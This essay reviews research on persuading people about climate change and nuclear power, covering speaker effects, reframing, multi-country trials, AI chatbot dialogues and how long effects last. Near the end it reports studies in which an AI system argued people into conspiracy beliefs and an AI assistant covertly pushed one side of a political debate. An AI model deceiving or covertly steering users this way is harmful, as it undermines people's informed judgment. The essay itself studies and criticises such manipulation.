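If people resist evidence because it seems to come from the other side, a speaker from their own side should help. Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2021) tested this outside the laboratory in *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising*. For a month, online advertisements in two competitive congressional districts showed Republicans videos by speakers chosen to appeal to them, including Bob Inglis, the former Republican congressman, and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian. In a sample of 1,600 people, the campaign increased by several percentage points Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful.

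That is a respectable result for advertisements that people could ignore. It doesn't show how much the speakers contributed, because no group saw the same arguments from a liberal. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) varied the speaker in *Correcting misinformation about climate change* and found that corrections were most persuasive when they came from Republicans. A Republican who accepts climate science is speaking against the party's usual interest, which is a good reason to think the speaker sincere. The finding therefore need not mean that listeners were protecting their identity.

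Experiments with chatbots separate these possibilities a little. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking to a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that warning people that a chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive. After the strongest warning, people rated it 0.31 standard deviations lower on persuasiveness. A speaker's supposed politics can evidently matter more than whether the speaker is a person. But someone following Bayes' rule would also distrust a biased source.

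Personal closeness may not be enough to change someone's mind. Researchers interviewed for *Coping with an antagonistic climate* (2025) described arguments with relatives and acquaintances who rejected climate change. When the researchers defended the honesty of scientists, some relatives replied, "well, I don't mean you". These relatives trusted the researcher they knew but not the profession. None of the researchers could recall changing anyone's mind, though a relative who did change their mind might not have told them.

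### Moral reframing and affirming values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position with values the audience already holds. Feinberg and Willer observed in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013) that environmental appeals are usually about care and harm, which liberals emphasise. When they appealed to purity instead, by presenting pollution as contamination, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

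Later evidence is less encouraging. A review on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, notes that researchers have had trouble finding frames that shift opinion on climate change. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports an attempt to repeat an experiment that presented environmental action as a way to preserve the nation's way of life. The benefit was hard to reproduce, and the researchers found some evidence that the appeal weakened left-wing participants' intentions to help the environment. If so, it resembles the geoengineering story, which made climate research less convincing to egalitarian communitarians.

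Value affirmation aims to make listeners more receptive without changing the argument. Before seeing unwelcome evidence, people write about something that matters to them, such as family or friendship. In theory, remembering other grounds for self-respect makes it easier to accept being wrong about one issue. Nyhan and Reifler tested this in a 2019 paper with three experiments, including one about rising global temperatures. A simple graph reduced false beliefs in all three, but affirmation did not consistently make people more willing to accept uncomfortable facts.

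This counts against the theory that people resist climate evidence mainly to protect their self-image. It is weaker evidence against identity-protective cognition, which is about protecting one's standing with other people, because writing about their family in an online survey doesn't reassure people that their friends would forgive a change of mind.

### Eleven exercises in 63 countries

Researchers usually test one method at a time, and their studies use different questions and participants, so the methods are hard to compare. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven methods in one experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person did one short exercise or read a neutral passage. Some read that climate change threatened their own area, and others read frightening news, a moral appeal or a statement that scientists agree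 about climate change. One group wrote a letter to a future child about what they were doing to protect the planet.

The effects were small, and a different exercise came first on each outcome:

- Making the danger feel closer strengthened belief in climate change most, by 2.3%.
- Writing the letter raised support for policies most, by 2.6%.
- Frightening news did most for willingness to share climate information, raising it by 12.1%.

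None of the exercises increased the effort people put into a tedious number task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. The benefits they did have were mostly among people who were not sceptical to begin with, so the average results give campaigners little reason to expect that the exercises would persuade sceptics.

A later study suggests that effort is sometimes easier to shift. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025) reports that people became more motivated to work for the climate when the danger was made to feel closer, or when their wish to defend existing arrangements was challenged. Two careful studies can get different results on effort because it depends so much on the task, and a person may care about the climate but find the task unbearable.

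### Conversations about a person's own doubts

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked people for their main reservation about climate change and had an AI system answer it, whereas the writer of a leaflet has to guess why a reader is sceptical. Of the 1,947 people who gave a reservation, 15% thought that climate change has natural causes, 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem and 8% worried about the economic cost of climate policies. A second group discussed an irrelevant topic with the system, and a third did the same and then read about the scientific consensus.

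Unlike reading about the consensus, the tailored conversation weakened people's confidence in their reservations. Both improved general attitudes to climate action, but the conversation had a larger effect, especially on willingness to make sacrifices. The conversation substantially reduced Republicans' reservations, though by less than Democrats' or independents'. About 35% to 40% of the effect remained after a month.

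Tailoring may explain only part of the effect. A conversation takes longer than a short statement, contains more facts and lets people ask questions. An AI system that gave everyone the same good arguments at the same length would be a better comparison.

A second experiment, by researchers at the University of Queensland, had more modest results. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* reports that conversations with ChatGPT had small and inconsistent effects on sceptics, which tended to shrink over time. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect had vanished within two weeks. The comparison group read a press release about a climate science report, which is a stricter comparison than a chat about an unrelated topic. That may explain some of the difference in the initial results,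 but it explains the rapid fading less well.

Remshard and colleagues studied 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about the climate. Some talked with a chatbot about which personal actions reduce emissions most. This chatbot had climate information and instructions to tailor its advice. Others used an ordinary chatbot, searched the web or did nothing. People who used the tailored chatbot ranked the actions more accurately than those who did nothing, by 0.23 standard deviations, but not clearly more accurately than those who searched the web. The tailored chatbot also raised intentions to take high-impact actions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with web search. Support for climate policies averaged about 86 out of 100 after the tailored chat and 85 without any intervention, so it had little room to rise.

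The table compares several of these approaches. They used different scales and audiences, so it is a rough guide.

| Approach and audience | Belief | Policy or action | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article, American sceptics (Tohidi and colleagues) | Up 0.23 standard deviations | No overall change | Same survey |
| Best of eleven exercises, 63 countries (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Up 2.3% | Policy support up 2.6%, no gain in tree planting | Same survey |
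| AI conversation, people with reservations (Czarnek and colleagues) | Weaker reservations | More willing to make sacrifices | 35–40% left after a month |
| AI conversation, sceptics (University of Queensland) | Small, inconsistent gains | No firm pattern | None left after two weeks |
| Tailored chatbot, concerned people (Remshard and colleagues) | Better ranking of actions | Stronger intentions, no gain in policy support | Same survey |

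Sceptics can also ignore the message, and none of the methods in the table can work if they do. *Using generative AI to increase sceptics engagement with climate science* describes an experiment with 2,000 people in which an AI system reworded the headlines of climate articles to suit sceptical readers while keeping them accurate. People bookmarked and upvoted the reworded articles more, and the effect was largest among the most sceptical, though getting their attention is only a first step towards persuading them.

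### What a lasting change would mean

Experiments on other political subjects show how persuasion fades over months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to an AI system about political issues for nine minutes on average, and 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for five to ten months. About 14% of the AI system's original effect remained, compared with 5% for expert human persuaders, whose remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that shrank to 40% of its size every month would fall to one ten-thousandth after ten months. The two experiments are too different to combine into a single curve, but they suggest that a small part of the change can last.

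A private conversation with a chatbot is an unusually safe place to change one's mind, because nobody in the person's group is listening and no friendships are at risk. If the incentive argument is right, a conservative might accept the evidence during the conversation, then lose confidence in it after spending time with people who don't accept it. A fading effect would fit that account, but ordinary forgetting could also explain it, since people also forget what they learn about topics no group cares about.

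If group pressure caused most of the fading, the effects of persuasion should fade faster for climate change than for less divisive subjects. After a month, the effects in the American climate experiment and the British political one were about the same size, which provides no evidence of faster fading. A firmer test would be to persuade the same people about climate change and a neutral subject, then check whether the climate effect disappeared sooner among those whose friends were all sceptics.

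It would be hard to explain a change of belief that lasted among friends who held the old view with a strong version of identity-protective cognition. A weaker version could still be true if people kept their new belief to themselves. Researchers would therefore need to find out what people say to their friends as well as how they answer surveys.

*Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) reports much more durable effects. In one test of climate advertising, the odds of an accurate belief about the speed of climate change were 2.25 times as high in the group exposed to the advertisements. In another, the odds of supporting investment in green energy were 3.5 times as high. If half the comparison group supported it, 78% of the exposed group would have. The differences persisted in surveys up to 229 days after the campaign began.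 But these were quasi-experiments, which lack full random assignment, so the groups may have differed before the campaign, and such a difference could also persist for 229 days.

Repeated exposure does not guarantee a large effect either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI assistant covertly promoted one side of the debate over a universal basic income. People who use an assistant for their own purposes may pay less attention to its political messages than people who have agreed to discuss a political question.

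### Facts about nuclear power

Experiments on nuclear information are fewer and mostly smaller. *Does nuclear energy produce neodymium?* reports four experiments from Britain and France. In the first two, with 198 and 204 people, participants were quicker to form new false beliefs about nuclear energy than about renewables. They even blamed nuclear power for hazardous substances that renewables produce. This suggests that a bad opinion of nuclear power can precede mistaken beliefs about it.

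In the other two experiments, 296 and 305 people read arguments for nuclear energy, including that it emits little carbon dioxide. They became less likely to think that it contributes to climate change. But if this false belief came from disliking nuclear energy, correcting it may leave much of the dislike in place. Tohidi and colleagues raise the same possibility about climate sceptics, whose mistaken beliefs may justify an existing preference for inaction.

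A Dutch experiment used fiction instead of factual arguments. For *Narrative influence on support of a public policy*, de Lint, Roßmann and Vostroknutov (2024) wrote two stories of about 300 words each. In both, renewable energy has expanded too slowly, and the main character faces either a damaged climate or dependence on foreign energy. The researchers then gave participants one euro each and measured how much they put into a common fund, described as a tax for building a nuclear plant that would lower everyone's electricity price.

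People who read a story gave an average of 77% of their money, compared with 65% and 67% in two control groups that read no story. Contributions could only range from nothing to everything, which limits their standard deviation, so the difference is at least 0.23 standard deviations. That is at least as large as the effect of news articles on American sceptics' beliefs about the climate. The difference was also in how much real money people gave, whereas the sceptics' donations did not change.

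That comparison favors the stories, because the Dutch participants were not opponents of nuclear power. In a survey of the first control group, however, about one in five people were unmoved by nearly all the arguments for nuclear power. They gave 29% of their money, compared with 73% among the rest. The researchers did not ask story readers the same questions, so nobody knows whether the stories affected people like these. The 45 people who had already played the game in the first control group did not give more after reading a story. De Lint and colleagues suggest that they remembered their earlier choice, but the stories may also be less persuasive to people who have already taken a position. The researchers measured everything within minutes, so they did not test whether the effect lasted.

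In Japan, *Information provision and social acceptance* found that randomly assigned information about energy and the environment changed people's acceptance of nuclear energy and waste. New European trials distinguish more carefully between people's knowledge of the facts and their support for nuclear energy. Smits (2026), in *Correcting Misperceptions about Nuclear Energy*, set out to count how many people in the Netherlands changed from wrong to correct answers about emissions, explosions, cooling towers and waste. Remes's Finnish trial, *Information and Support for Nuclear Power* (2025), gives half its participants a description of small reactors, including what remains uncertain about their waste. It asks all participants how they would vote in a referendum and whether they would accept a reactor in their own municipality.

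On both climate policy and nuclear energy, people correct a factual belief more readily than they change their support for a policy. For nuclear energy, there is almost no evidence about how firm opponents respond or how long an effect lasts, so we cannot tell whether the left resists reassuring facts about reactors as strongly as the right resists alarming facts about the climate.

### Planning for the sea in southeast Florida

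It may be possible to act on evidence without first persuading people to believe it. Kahan describes research in which students who said they didn't believe in evolution could still learn how natural selection works, though learning it did not make them more likely to say they believed it. Making belief a goal of the lesson is thought to make learning harder, because students then have to choose between the science and their identity.

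Local government in southeast Florida offers a possible parallel. In 2010 Palm Beach, Broward, Miami-Dade and Monroe counties formed a compact to prepare for climate change together. They agreed on a common forecast of sea-level rise for their engineers to use, and in 2012 they published a joint plan with 110 recommendations. Much of the work concerned drains, roads and drinking water. High tides were already flooding streets, and salt water was moving into the wells. A Republican official could support a new pump without taking a side in the national dispute over climate change.

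This fits the idea that people reason differently about a local problem than about a national symbol. But it is only one region, and nobody randomly assigned counties to discuss either local flooding or global climate change. Residents of a flooding city also have a personal reason to get the facts right, so under the incentive argument, we would expect more agreement there however officials described the problem. The counties were also less politically mixed than accounts of the compact can suggest, since Barack Obama had won all four in 2008. Finally, officials who sign a plan may agree with one another more than their voters do.

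People do not always agree about a danger even when it is local. In North Carolina, a scientific panel advised the state in 2010 to plan for about a metre of sea-level rise by 2100. A group representing coastal counties objected, fearing for property and development because the forecast could lead to limits on building. In 2012 the legislature barred the state's coastal regulators from setting official rates of sea-level rise for four years. The difference between the two states may have depended more on what the forecasts would have cost property owners than on whether people thought of the problem as local.

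### Two messages

Suppose Grace, who is an egalitarian communitarian, opposes nuclear power because she thinks it kills more people than other sources of electricity. An environmentalist she respects might write to her:

> You said deaths were your main worry, so I looked them up. Including Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, and coal about 25. Wind and solar are about as safe as nuclear. These figures don't show whether new reactors are worth their cost, or where the waste should go.

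Henry, a hierarchical individualist, thinks that the sun is causing global warming. A retired military officer might write to him:

> You're right that the sun has changed the climate in the past. But if it were causing the warming now, the upper atmosphere should be warming too. It has cooled while the air near the ground has warmed, which is what extra carbon dioxide would do. We can argue about taxes separately.

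Each message makes several choices, and the evidence behind them is uneven:

| Choice | For Grace | For Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the person's own reason | By analogy with climate | Supported by AI conversations, though tailoring was not tested alone |
| Give a specific fact | Supported for beliefs about emissions, untested for death rates | Supported for beliefs, weak for policy support |
| Use a speaker from the person's side | By analogy with climate | Supported by the advertising trial and the experiment on corrections |
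| Say what the fact leaves open | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Leave the remedy out | Not applicable, because the dispute is about a remedy | Some support, since a call for stricter limits made individualists less receptive |

The message to Henry could instead mention nuclear power as a remedy, but the experiments that paired nuclear power with climate evidence do not show that this works better than mentioning no remedy. The main reason to state what the facts leave open is honesty. Doing so might also help, because Dutch readers who found the character in the second story manipulative gave less money, though this was only a correlation.

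Neither message is likely to change a vote. A realistic success would be that Grace stops saying nuclear power is deadlier than coal but still opposes a new plant because of its price.

### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued either for it or against it. The system could persuade people to believe such theories as well as to doubt them. A method's success at changing minds about the climate therefore doesn't show that it works better for true claims than for false ones. Afterwards, the researchers told participants when the system had deceived them and had it correct its false claims.

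De Lint and her colleagues distinguish between helping people understand a decision and getting them to accept it. They are more comfortable with persuasive stories once a democracy has made a decision than while it is still deciding. They also propose that public bodies publish an explanation of how and why they constructed a story. This would let critics see which arguments the author left out, but most readers of a 300-word story will not look up the explanation.

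Secrecy is a better warning sign than emotion. A true account of a flood can be frightening and still help someone judge the danger. But people can't take the purpose of a covert campaign through an AI assistant into account, even if every sentence is accurate. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging an AI system by whether conversations with it change people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll, where citizens discuss a question in organised groups. This standard is useful for detecting a slanted AI system, but citizens who deliberate carefully can still be wrong.

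Some communicators aim to teach people something rather than change their opinions. Kaiping Chen, who studied climate conversations with a chatbot, says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, "We wanted them to learn something". A communicator with that aim could count Grace's correction as a success even if she never supports a reactor.

People trying to persuade others may also reason from identity themselves. A climate campaigner might correct every doubt about warming but not the popular mistake that warming causes skin cancer, because that mistake doesn't harm the cause. An advocate of nuclear power might quote its death rate and never mention the cost of the Vogtle reactors. De Lint and her colleagues justify their choice of subject by citing research that more nuclear power would benefit the Netherlands, which Dutch opponents dispute.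 *The World Wants New Nuclear* reports tests of which benefits of advanced reactors appeal to people, using 13,500 participants in eight countries. An advocate can use such tests to decide which benefits to emphasise, but not to find out whether the reactors would deliver them.

Research on motivated reasoning itself appeals to anyone who wants to believe that their opponents are irrational. A campaigner who cites it against climate sceptics could try judging a reassuring report on nuclear waste by the same standard, and an advocate of nuclear power could do the same with an alarming report on the climate.
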